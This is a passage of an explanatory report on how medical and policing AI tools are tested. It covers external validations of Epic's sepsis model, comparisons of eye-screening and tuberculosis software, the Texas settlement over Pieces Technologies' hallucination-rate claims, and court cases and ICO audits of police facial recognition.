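Because Michigan might have been an unusually hard place to predict sepsis, Lyons and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's model on more than 800,000 stays at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the individual results.

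| Hospital | Stays with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The model performed below Epic's range at all nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worst where sepsis was most common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, so the model may be most useful in hospitals with milder cases, which have fewer sepsis cases to find.

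Patel and colleagues combined the nine hospitals with the two Michigan studies and got an average AUC of 0.65, with a margin of error from 0.61 to 0.70. The individual AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital. The two Michigan studies also cover overlapping dates at the same hospital, so the average probably counts some stays twice.

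### The redesigned version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out, according to Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Customers received it in the second half of 2022. It uses a large set of small decision trees instead of one formula, and it defines cases by Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

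In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

Several groups have now tested the new version. Currey and Tarabichi got an AUC of 0.90 in one emergency department in 2025, against 0.77 for the old version. In the largest single-system test, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the model during 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham in New England without showing its scores to clinicians. The table compares their results with those of the two 2026 studies already described, all using Sepsis-3.

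| Test | Hospitals | Trained locally | AUC per patient | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Four health systems | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Nine hospitals | Yes | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Three hospitals | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.88 for the new version and a positive predictive value of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. Outside tests broadly support these figures. The new version also improves on the old one, which scored only 0.65 to 0.84 when Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients. The benefit of local training is less clear. The three hospitals that used the model without local training did about as well as the others, but no study has compared locally trained and untrained versions on the same patients.

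The high AUCs are partly due to the choice of patients. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those people had sepsis. Including them raises the AUC because it is easy to rank a patient with sepsis above someone with a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients, so its AUC of 0.63 is not directly comparable with the new version's headline figures.

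The definition of sepsis still matters too. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

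The positive predictive values are for the thresholds that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. A salesperson could truthfully quote the SEP-1 result as the best of the three, even though 93% of the alerts at its threshold were wrong.

Hospitals cannot copy each other's thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point.

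Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count result. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Many of those patients may have arrived with sepsis, in which case no software could have given much warning.

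### Does the new version still follow the doctors?

The new version's inputs still include the medicines a patient has received, so Wong and colleagues repeated the test for leakage. When they excluded every score after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by only one to three points, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the hospital. These results are by far the strongest evidence that the redesign fixed a real fault.

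At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy under Sepsis-3 when they ignored scores after an order for cultures or antibiotics. This result is weaker than it looks because they had already set the start of Sepsis-3 at the first culture or antibiotics, which left very little for the extra cut to remove. Ignoring scores after the first lactate order did lower the AUC, from 0.89 to 0.75. But a measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that this cut also changed the mix of patients, so the fall may not be due to leakage alone.

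The ground truth also depends on what clinicians do. Sepsis-3, as these researchers applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis no doctor suspected. The 60% sensitivity therefore covers only cases that doctors eventually recognised. An alarm is most valuable for the patients doctors miss, and nobody knows how many of them the model would find. Reviewing the full records of a random sample of patients by hand would give an estimate.

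The official starting time may also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, the model's median warning came 3.4 hours before patients met that definition, which many of those clinicians would have considered late. But clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a written case than on a busy ward.

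### Counting patients or counting alarms

Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per score from the same stays because the two methods use different scores. For a patient with sepsis, the per-patient method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alarms from earlier in the stay. For a patient without sepsis, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. A nurse cannot choose hours this way because nobody yet knows whether or when the patient will develop sepsis.

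The false alarm rate also depends on how alerts are counted. There were six false alerts for each true one when counted per patient, and 24 when counted per score. Wong and colleagues found that changing the time limit had the same effect. If an alert counted as correct when sepsis followed at any point in the stay, staff needed to check four to eight alerts to find a case. If sepsis had to follow within four hours, they needed to check 24 at Emory and 69 at Michigan.

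Hospitals often mute a patient's alarm for several hours after it goes off, which reduces the number of alarms but doesn't make the remaining ones more reliable. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC per score fell to 0.53. If a patient has a false alarm and later develops sepsis, the mute can silence the correct alarm.

Both ways of counting are valid. The per-patient figure is a fair guide to the workload if the first alert puts a patient on a list for closer observation, but the per-score figure is closer to what nurses experience if every alert interrupts them.

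### Whether the alerts help patients

Whether a sepsis model helps patients depends on how staff respond to it as well as on its AUC. Even a model with a modest AUC can help if it makes staff act sooner on a few patients, but a high AUC is no use if they ignore the model. Measuring the benefit therefore requires a study of how the model affects care.

The best evidence for Epic's first version is a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which tested alerts sent to emergency department clinicians and pharmacists. Epic (2021) reported that patients got antibiotics faster and had better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment such as overdoses of antibiotics or fluids. Epic had an interest in publicising the trial, but Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes the study as independent. Random allocation also makes it much stronger evidence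 than a before-and-after comparison. The trial tested the alert together with the pharmacists who responded to it, so a hospital that installs only the software should not expect the same benefit.

Other results are mixed. Burgin and colleagues, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after their hospital introduced the alerts. But they identified the patients by billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which can lower the death rate even if the alerts save nobody. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases and 20 of the patients die. If the alerts lead staff to record another 50 mild cases, one of which is fatal, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% and the odds of dying fall by about 35%.

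Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that a sepsis algorithm other than Epic's was associated with almost 20% fewer deaths over two years and treatment nearly two hours sooner. That result shows that sepsis alerts can be worth having, but another company's or hospital's success is not evidence that Epic's alerts work.

None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the new version improved care. In two, it ran without showing staff its alerts. In the third, Wong and colleagues collected data at hospitals where staff already saw the alerts, but they had no comparison group. A hospital about to switch versions could randomly assign wards or patients to the old or new alerts, then compare how soon patients got antibiotics and how many died.

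## Medical imaging and AI note-writing: shared tests and contested claims

Each test of Epic's sepsis model covered only that product, and the patients differed between hospitals. Software that reads medical images allows a stricter comparison, because several products can read the same photograph or X-ray. Researchers gather images that none of the companies has used to build its software, establish the ground truth and run every product on all of them. Differences in the results then come from the products and their settings, not from the patients. But companies can refuse to take part, and the researchers still have to decide what counts as a correct answer.

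### Seven eye-screening systems

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, *diabetic retinopathy*, can cause blindness, so screening programmes photograph patients' retinas and refer those with signs of disease to a specialist. In 2016 Google researchers reported that their software detected cases needing referral with a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93%, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*.

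Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, tested seven systems from five companies on 311,604 photographs that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) took of 23,724 patients in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Each company sent its finished software on a computer with no internet connection. For every visit, the software had to refer the patient if it found any retinopathy or if the photographs were too poor to read. Against the VA graders' original decisions, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%.

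The researchers counted ungradable photographs as cases for referral, so the worst system's 51% does not mean that it missed half of the eye disease. About 46% of the cases were visits with ungradable photographs (3,861, compared with 4,604 visits with retinopathy). If a system read a photograph that the human grader could not, and correctly found a healthy eye, this counted as a miss.

A smaller comparison gives better evidence of how well the systems detect disease. Three eye doctors regraded the photographs from 735 visits without seeing the earlier decisions, and a retina specialist settled their disagreements. Measured against these new grades, the VA's own graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only one system, labelled G, was about as good on both. Systems E and F had a sensitivity of 92.7% but wrongly referred more people than the graders did.

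System A wrongly referred fewer people than the graders did, but it missed 25.6% of the cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, while the graders missed none. The published percentage and significance test are consistent with 11 missed cases out of 43. Many health services refer patients only from the moderate stage onwards. At that cut-off, systems E, F and G did as well as the graders, while A, B and C did significantly worse.

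Lee and colleagues estimated that one of the three adequate systems could save the VA $1.5 million to $1.8 million in ophthalmologists' time per 100,000 screenings. But buyers could not identify that system, because the researchers had agreed to keep secret which product was which. Only five of the 23 companies they invited took part. UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* named the five (Eyenuk, Retina-AI Health, AirDoc, Retmarker and OphtAI) without matching them to the letters, so a clinic that used one of their products could not tell whether it had bought A or G.

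Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, compare this to a cancer trial that finds a drug prolongs survival but does not name the drug. They also point out that the systems performed worse than in the vendors' in-house evaluations. Some of that gap is probably due to image quality, since many earlier studies had excluded poor-quality images.

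### Five tuberculosis products in Dhaka

*Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison on chest X-rays, in which the companies' software did much better. The study used the records of 23,954 people aged 15 or over who had come to three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Nearly all had symptoms such as a cough or fever. Everyone had an X-ray and gave a sputum sample for Xpert, a laboratory test that detects the tuberculosis bacterium, and 3,675 people (15.3%) tested positive. The software was meant to identify who needed the sputum test.

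Three Bangladeshi radiologists had also read the X-rays, one radiologist per image. When the grades "highly suggestive of TB" and "possibly TB" both counted as positive, the radiologists' sensitivity was 88.5% and their specificity 62.5%. The researchers set each product's threshold to match that sensitivity and found specificities of 64.1% to 76.7%. The product with the highest specificity, qXR, would have sent about 2,900 fewer people without tuberculosis for a sputum test than the radiologists would.

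The World Health Organization's target for such a tool is a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70%. Only two of the five products met it:

| Product | AUC | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| qXR | 0.91 | 0.60 | 74.3% |
| CAD4TB | 0.90 | 0.50 | 72.9% |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | 0.89 | 0.60 | 67.2% |
| InferRead DR | 0.85 | 0.34 | 62.1% |
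| JF CXR-1 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 61.1% |

JF CXR-1 and InferRead DR have the same AUC but very different score scales. At a threshold of 0.80, JF CXR-1 found 93% of the tuberculosis cases and InferRead DR found 35%. A clinic that switched from JF CXR-1 to InferRead DR and kept the 0.80 threshold would miss about two-thirds of cases.

Qin and colleagues chose these thresholds after seeing the results for the same patients, which a clinic cannot do. The comparison therefore shows what each product can achieve after tuning for Dhaka, but not how it would perform when first used elsewhere. All five products did worse with people over 60 and those who had previously had tuberculosis, perhaps because the software misclassifies old scars as active disease. A clinic with many such patients would need to recheck its threshold.

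### Why the Dhaka products did better

Picture quality probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Photographs from 11% of the veterans' visits were ungradable. In Dhaka, where all the X-rays came from one model of fixed machine, only 16 of the 24,009 people enrolled lacked a clear one. Among the veterans, the systems did better overall in Atlanta than in Seattle. Atlanta staff routinely used drops to widen the pupil and retook bad photographs, and 2.5% of visits there were ungradable, against 16.2% in Seattle.

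The Dhaka study also had a firmer ground truth than the veterans study. Xpert misses some cases that a laboratory culture would find, but it detects bacteria and does not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. In the veterans study, the ground truth was another person's opinion of the same photograph. Eye specialists often disagree about mild disease, which can be diagnosed from a single tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

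The people the software was compared with also differed. The VA's graders found every case of moderate or worse disease in the readable photographs of the regraded set, so no product could find more. The Dhaka radiologists left much more room for improvement, but they knew only the patient's age and sex, which is less than a doctor in a clinic would know. The claim "better than radiologists" therefore depends on how well three radiologists in one city performed, as well as on the software.

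### Named products in London and Tanzania

More recent comparisons of eye-screening software name the products. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) tested eight of the 25 systems they had invited, using 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The English screening programme wants to know whether software could replace the first human grader, leaving people to check only the images it flags.

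All eight systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous form of the disease. They differed much more in how often they flagged people with no visible retinopathy, with false positive rates ranging from 4.3% to 61.4%. For every 1,000 such people, one product would send 43 to a human grader and another would send 614, so the second would save the service far less work.

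Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that performance was equitable across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, and their results support this for sensitivity to the more serious disease. But within a single product, the false positive rate differed between groups by anywhere from 0.5 to 44 percentage points. Human graders would correct most of these false positives before anyone went to a clinic, so the unfairness would mostly mean extra grading work and slower results.

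The newest comparison is the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026). Researchers ran four products on 2,068 photographs of 689 people from a screening programme in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. Graders from the English screening programme supplied the ground truth, and 379 of the patients needed referral. The counts below are the published percentages multiplied by the number of patients.

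| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 379 | Wrongly referred, of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI/Remidio | 93.7% | 70.3% | 24 | 92 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 31 | 84 |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 40 | 72 |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61 | 65 |

The ranking by sensitivity is the exact reverse of the ranking by specificity. One would expect this if the products were about equally good and their makers had set different thresholds, so the table may reflect those settings more than quality. The study was too small to show which product was best. For proliferative disease, three products found all 93 cases and SELENA+ missed one.

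These tests are all weakened by letting companies choose whether to enter. The Tanzanian researchers started with 26 systems and ended with four, partly because some developers refused or did not reply. A company that expects a bad result has good reason to stay away, so the published range of results probably makes the market as a whole look better than it is. Cleland and colleagues accept that naming products may make this worse, and propose publishing the list of companies that were invited. Several of them ran the London and Tanzanian comparisons, so they are not neutral about the method, but a list of refusals would take little effort to publish and would give buyers some useful information.

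### Pictures the software cannot read

When the Tanzanian study excluded images that human graders had judged ungradable, the products' sensitivities rose from a range of 83.9–93.7% to 91.2–96.6%, with the same software and patients.

Suppose, for example, that a clinic photographs 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The software cannot read the photographs of 200 people, including 30 with the disease. Older patients often have cloudier eyes and more disease. Among the other 800 people, the software correctly classifies 90% of those with the disease and 90% of those without it.

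| What happens to the 200 unreadable cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The tester leaves them out | 63 of 70 (90%) | 657 of 730 (90%) |
| The clinic refers them all, and all attend | 93 of 100 (93%) | 657 of 900 (73%) |
| The clinic refers them all, and none attend | 63 of 100 (63%) | 827 of 900 (92%) |

A brochure could truthfully quote the first row, but a real clinic would fall between the other two rows, depending on how far away the specialist is and whether patients can take another day off work.

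Google's software for grading diabetic retinopathy did well on Thai patients in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), but that study analysed only gradable images, 25,326 of them. Google then put the system into 11 clinics in Thailand, which had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited regularly over eight months, watching nurses use the system and interviewing them.

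Google's software rejected more than a fifth of the eye images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). It was designed to reject images below a certain quality, and the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. The system also had to upload every image. It could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, but on one morning a slow connection limited a clinic to ten patients in its first two hours.

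None of these problems would appear in a sensitivity figure from stored photographs. The tool did help in the clinics, though. The older process could take up to ten weeks to return a result, and Emma Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that Google also changed the rules during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing the rejected pictures alongside the patient's records, so patients no longer automatically had to travel. The change spared some patients a journey but returned to specialists some of the work the software was meant to take over.

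Observation and interviews are good ways to find out why a system fails, but they don't produce an error rate for the whole process. To get one, the researchers would have had to follow every patient whose image the software rejected and find out who had the disease. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that rejection rates in community screening vary from 8% to 39%, a range that may include the Thai clinics.

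### What a regulator checks

In the United States, a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell software that diagnoses disease. Most makers show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which does not always require a new study with patients. A new kind of device with no predecessor can take a route called De Novo. In April 2018 the FDA cleared IDx-DR, the first product to use this route for diagnosing retinopathy without a doctor, after a trial with 900 people at ten primary-care sites. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7% for disease beyond the mild stage.

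That trial is stronger evidence than most vendor figures because it took place in the kind of clinic that would use the product. But authorised products can differ widely in accuracy. One of the seven systems in the veterans' study had FDA approval, but because of the anonymity agreement, readers cannot tell whether it performed well. All eight systems in the London test carried the CE mark, which shows regulatory approval in Europe, and their false positive rates ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. When Google began working in the Thai clinics, neither US nor European regulators explicitly required proof that a product improves patients' health.

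Makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices after sale. This works better for a pump that breaks than for software that misses a disease. If software misses a patient's retinopathy, the patient may lose sight years later, and nobody may connect the two. Even complete reports would include only the misses that someone noticed, without the number of patients screened. Lee and colleagues therefore want trials to continue after approval, as each product enters clinical use.

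Software also changes faster than trials can evaluate it. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, so that a maker can update its product without a new application each time. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) was the first independent comparison of successive versions of Lunit's tuberculosis software. It used X-rays from a screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City. A hospital could keep its own set of X-rays with known answers and test the software on them after every update.

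Software that only drafts notes for a doctor to check has generally fallen outside the FDA's device rules. Hospitals that buy it usually have no FDA summary of test results and must rely more heavily on what the seller tells them.

### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that reads a patient's electronic record and drafts summaries of the hospital stay. Like other programs that generate text, it can produce a *hallucination*, a plausible statement that the record does not support. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), Pieces advertised a rate under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under one per 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two thresholds are equal, since 0.001% is one in 100,000.

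In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced what he called a first-of-its-kind settlement with Pieces Technologies. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the company's software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The state alleged that the rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have broken its consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission used the same kind of law against IntelliVision's facial recognition claims a few months later.

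Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had signed the five-year agreement to show "leadership, transparency, and collaboration", and that the state could end it after one year. According to Healthcare Dive, the company also stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement in the office's press release.

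The agreement did not establish the true error rate. It requires Pieces either to explain clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, to have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company can therefore keep advertising its error rate without an outside test, provided it defines the rate. It must also make sure that hospital staff know how far they can rely on the software. These terms are milder than they sound in a press release, but requiring a definition is right because the advertised rate means little without one.

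Suppose reviewers check 100 AI-written summaries of 20 sentences each. They find ten invented statements across eight summaries and judge that two of them, in separate summaries, could harm the patient.

| What the reviewers count | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Summaries with any invented statement | 8% |
| Summaries with a harmful one | 2% |
| Sentences with any invented statement | 0.5% |
| Sentences with a harmful one | 0.1% |

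The rates calculated from the same 100 summaries differ 80-fold. A seller could truthfully quote the last row as a "severe hallucination rate", but a doctor who reads whole summaries needs the first or second row. None of the four rates includes omissions. Leaving out a penicillin allergy would not count as a hallucination, though the patient may be given penicillin as a result.

The advertised rate is also so low that it would be very hard to confirm. Even if reviewers checked 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, 300 times what Pieces claimed. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with the usual 95% confidence, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take clinicians 25,000 hours. A company could check faster with software, but the rate would then cover only the errors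 that the software can recognise.

Pieces had by then generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of one severe error per 100,000 summaries, about 54 of them would contain one, and at 0.3%, about 16,000 would. A hospital could have clinicians check a random sample of a few thousand summaries against the full records, which would at least show whether the higher rate is plausible.

Science News' *Open wide and say AI, + H2O from fog and more* describes a review of studies that evaluated language models in health care. Only 5% of the studies had used real patient data, and few had looked at practical tasks such as summarising a consultation. Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition program that some note-writing tools rely on, has inserted racial commentary and imaginary medical treatments into its transcripts. A reviewer who has only the finished note cannot always catch such errors,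 because an invented treatment can look ordinary on the page, so an audit also needs the recording.

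## Who can demand the evidence

An auditor who needs the recording behind a clinical note, or the list of faces behind an arrest, has to get it from a hospital, police force or company that may not want to share it. Some public bodies can force disclosure. Consumer authorities acted against IntelliVision and Pieces over their advertising, and Indian judges and people filing information requests obtained the few figures known about Delhi's software. In Britain, where the police publish more, judges and the data protection regulator have applied the pressure, but they have mostly examined whether the police had proper rules and rarely how often the software is wrong.

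### Bridges and the duty to check for bias

In August 2020 Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned in the street, won a case in the Court of Appeal against the force's use of live facial recognition. The court found that officers had too much freedom to choose where to use it and whom to look for. According to *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, the court also found that the force had breached its *public sector equality duty* by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. This duty requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes.

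The force had tried to answer the question from its own records. The judgment sets out its analysis of 290 alerts. Of the 188 alerts for men, 64 (34%) were correct, and of the 102 for women, 18 (18%) were. These are positive predictive values, so they could differ even with unbiased software if fewer wanted women than wanted men walked past. To compare false positive identification rates, the force would have needed to know how many men and women had passed the cameras, but it had deleted that data to protect their privacy. The judges accepted that the deletion was a safeguard, but said that the software might still be biased and that somebody had to test it.

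NEC, which made the software, would not disclose details of the photographs used to train it because they were commercially confidential, so its evidence could not settle whether the software was biased either. The judges found this understandable, but held that the force could not leave its own legal duty to its supplier. They found that the force had never checked the software for bias, but not that the software was biased.

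This gave other forces a strong reason to pay for a test. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues report in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case* that the Metropolitan Police now relies on the National Physical Laboratory's 2022 field trial to meet its equality duty. So a judgment about procedure probably helped produce one of the few published measurements of how many wanted people a street camera misses. But the duty requires only reasonable steps and sets no maximum error rate, so a force might meet it with a test too small to detect a doubled error rate for one group.

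### What Thompson's case left out

Shaun Thompson's case could have tested that evidence. In February 2024 the software matched him with a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Laboratory tests do not measure the risk of mistaking someone for a sibling, because their false positive rates come from comparing volunteers with strangers.

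Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, lost their High Court case in April 2026. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), they argued that the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy on live facial recognition left officers too much discretion. They did not argue that the technology was unlawful in principle or that the police used it disproportionately. The judges disagreed with them because the policy limits deployments to crime and missing-person hotspots, events and important sites that need protection, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) explains that the force finds crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons, scoring them on three years of crime data and selecting those in the top quarter for each local command.

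The court therefore examined a document, and it refused to admit a professor's reports on the effectiveness and geographical reach of the cameras and much of Carlo's own testimony, both of which would have widened the case. The claimants made no claim under the equality duty and did not challenge the National Physical Laboratory's methods or conclusions, so nobody argued in court about whether seven people with false matches were enough to show that the software treats ethnic groups equally.

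Oswald and colleagues list questions that the judges raised but could not decide. One concerns the watchlists, which recently held between 10,000 and 17,000 names. Two lists used in different places were exactly the same size, and the judges agreed that this was hard to explain as a coincidence. If the force had reused a list, it might not have followed its own policy, but the case was only about what the policy said.

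The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that intervened in the case, reported that the number of people correctly identified in a deployment averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, with a high of 0.16%. On a list of 10,000 names, the average would be six people. Like the Delhi Police's 2%, this figure does not measure the software's accuracy, because most people on the list were probably nowhere near the camera. It is better evidence about whether such long lists are useful, which the judges said was not for them to decide.

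The police drew wider conclusions from the judgment. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said it showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability" had been part of the design from the start. He cited 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year. The force has good evidence that false alerts are rare, but that evidence did not come from the court, which had said it was not concerned with the merits of the technology.

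The claimants plan to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. An appeal on the same grounds would again concern the policy. Someone who wanted a court to examine accuracy would do better to bring a new claim under the equality duty, as Bridges did, with an expert who could explain the weaknesses of the 2022 trial.

### Evidence for one defendant

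American courts more often face the question in criminal cases, where the defendant wants to know how the police found him. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey police investigated an armed robbery using a still from a security video. Analysts in New York ran a face search that returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and witnesses then picked him from sets of photographs. His lawyers asked for the name of the software, its error rates, its results in NIST's tests, the original and edited probe images, the other candidates and their scores, and the analyst's qualifications.

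The trial judge refused, but the appeals court ruled that Arteaga was entitled to this kind of evidence because it was directly relevant to the reliability of the identification. The list could almost serve as a specification for auditing a single search. It covers both the algorithm and the human steps around it, whereas the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software and the High Court reviewed only the policy.

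A Florida appeals court had ruled the other way in *Lynch v. State* (2018). A man convicted of selling drugs asked for the other faces that the software had returned. The court refused because he could not show that those people resembled him, and therefore that the pictures would have helped his defence, though he could hardly have shown this without seeing them.

Even a generous disclosure rule helps only defendants who know that police used a facial recognition search, and police do not always mention it. Most American prosecutions also end in a guilty plea, often before the defence has examined the evidence. Any evidence a defendant does obtain usually stays in the case file. Researchers could learn from a hundred such files how searches go wrong, but they could not calculate an error rate for all searches, because the files would leave out searches that never led to a charge.

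### What the ICO's audits examine

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a regulator, can require British police forces to produce documents without waiting for somebody to sue, but it has to know what to ask for. When the bias in the Police National Database's software became public in December 2025, the ICO said it had learned of the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. It asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity".

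By then the ICO's audits were under way. The first covered live and retrospective searches by South Wales Police and Gwent Police, and the ICO published a summary in August 2025. The audit found a "high level of assurance", according to Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. The auditors examined how the forces governed the technology and protected people's information, but did not measure how often the technology was wrong. The ICO (2025) warned that the result did not give "the green light to all police forces".

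A police officer quoted by Computer Weekly welcomed the audit as independent assurance that the forces were complying with data protection law. In the same statement, he said there had been no false alerts in South Wales for several years. Both claims may be true, but readers could easily think the audit had confirmed the second.

The Essex audit is the clearest example of a force being rated on how it manages risk rather than on how accurate its cameras are. The ICO visited in November 2025, after the force had paused its cameras, and gave it a reasonable level of assurance for live facial recognition and a high level for retrospective searches. According to Biometric Update, the auditors noted that the force had escalated its accuracy and bias risks to a working group and a strategic board. The force could have earned the same rating whether the Cambridge study or the National Physical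 Laboratory was right about how many people on its watchlist the cameras missed.

The audits still made useful facts public. Wilding and Booth report that the public learned of the Essex pause through the ICO. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) also told every force to test routinely for bias, including bias caused by the choice of people on the watchlist. This is sensible because no laboratory test of the software can detect that kind of bias. In research the ICO published alongside this advice, 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use, ahead of officer training (35%) and safeguards against bias (33%).

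In August 2026 the ICO reported on its audits of five police forces. Winson writes in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part. The areas for improvement included training, record-keeping, image sources, and checks that the systems are accurate. So the ICO looked at whether each force checks accuracy and left the measurement to the force.

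Its audit of the Metropolitan Police, which Thompson's case had delayed, followed in November with 29 recommendations, compared with an average of about 21 for the first five forces. The difference is weak evidence of how accurate London's system is, because a recommendation to update a training manual counts the same as one to test the software.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, looked more closely at the human steps by inspecting how investigators used search results, but it did not produce an error rate either.

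### Laws that require a test

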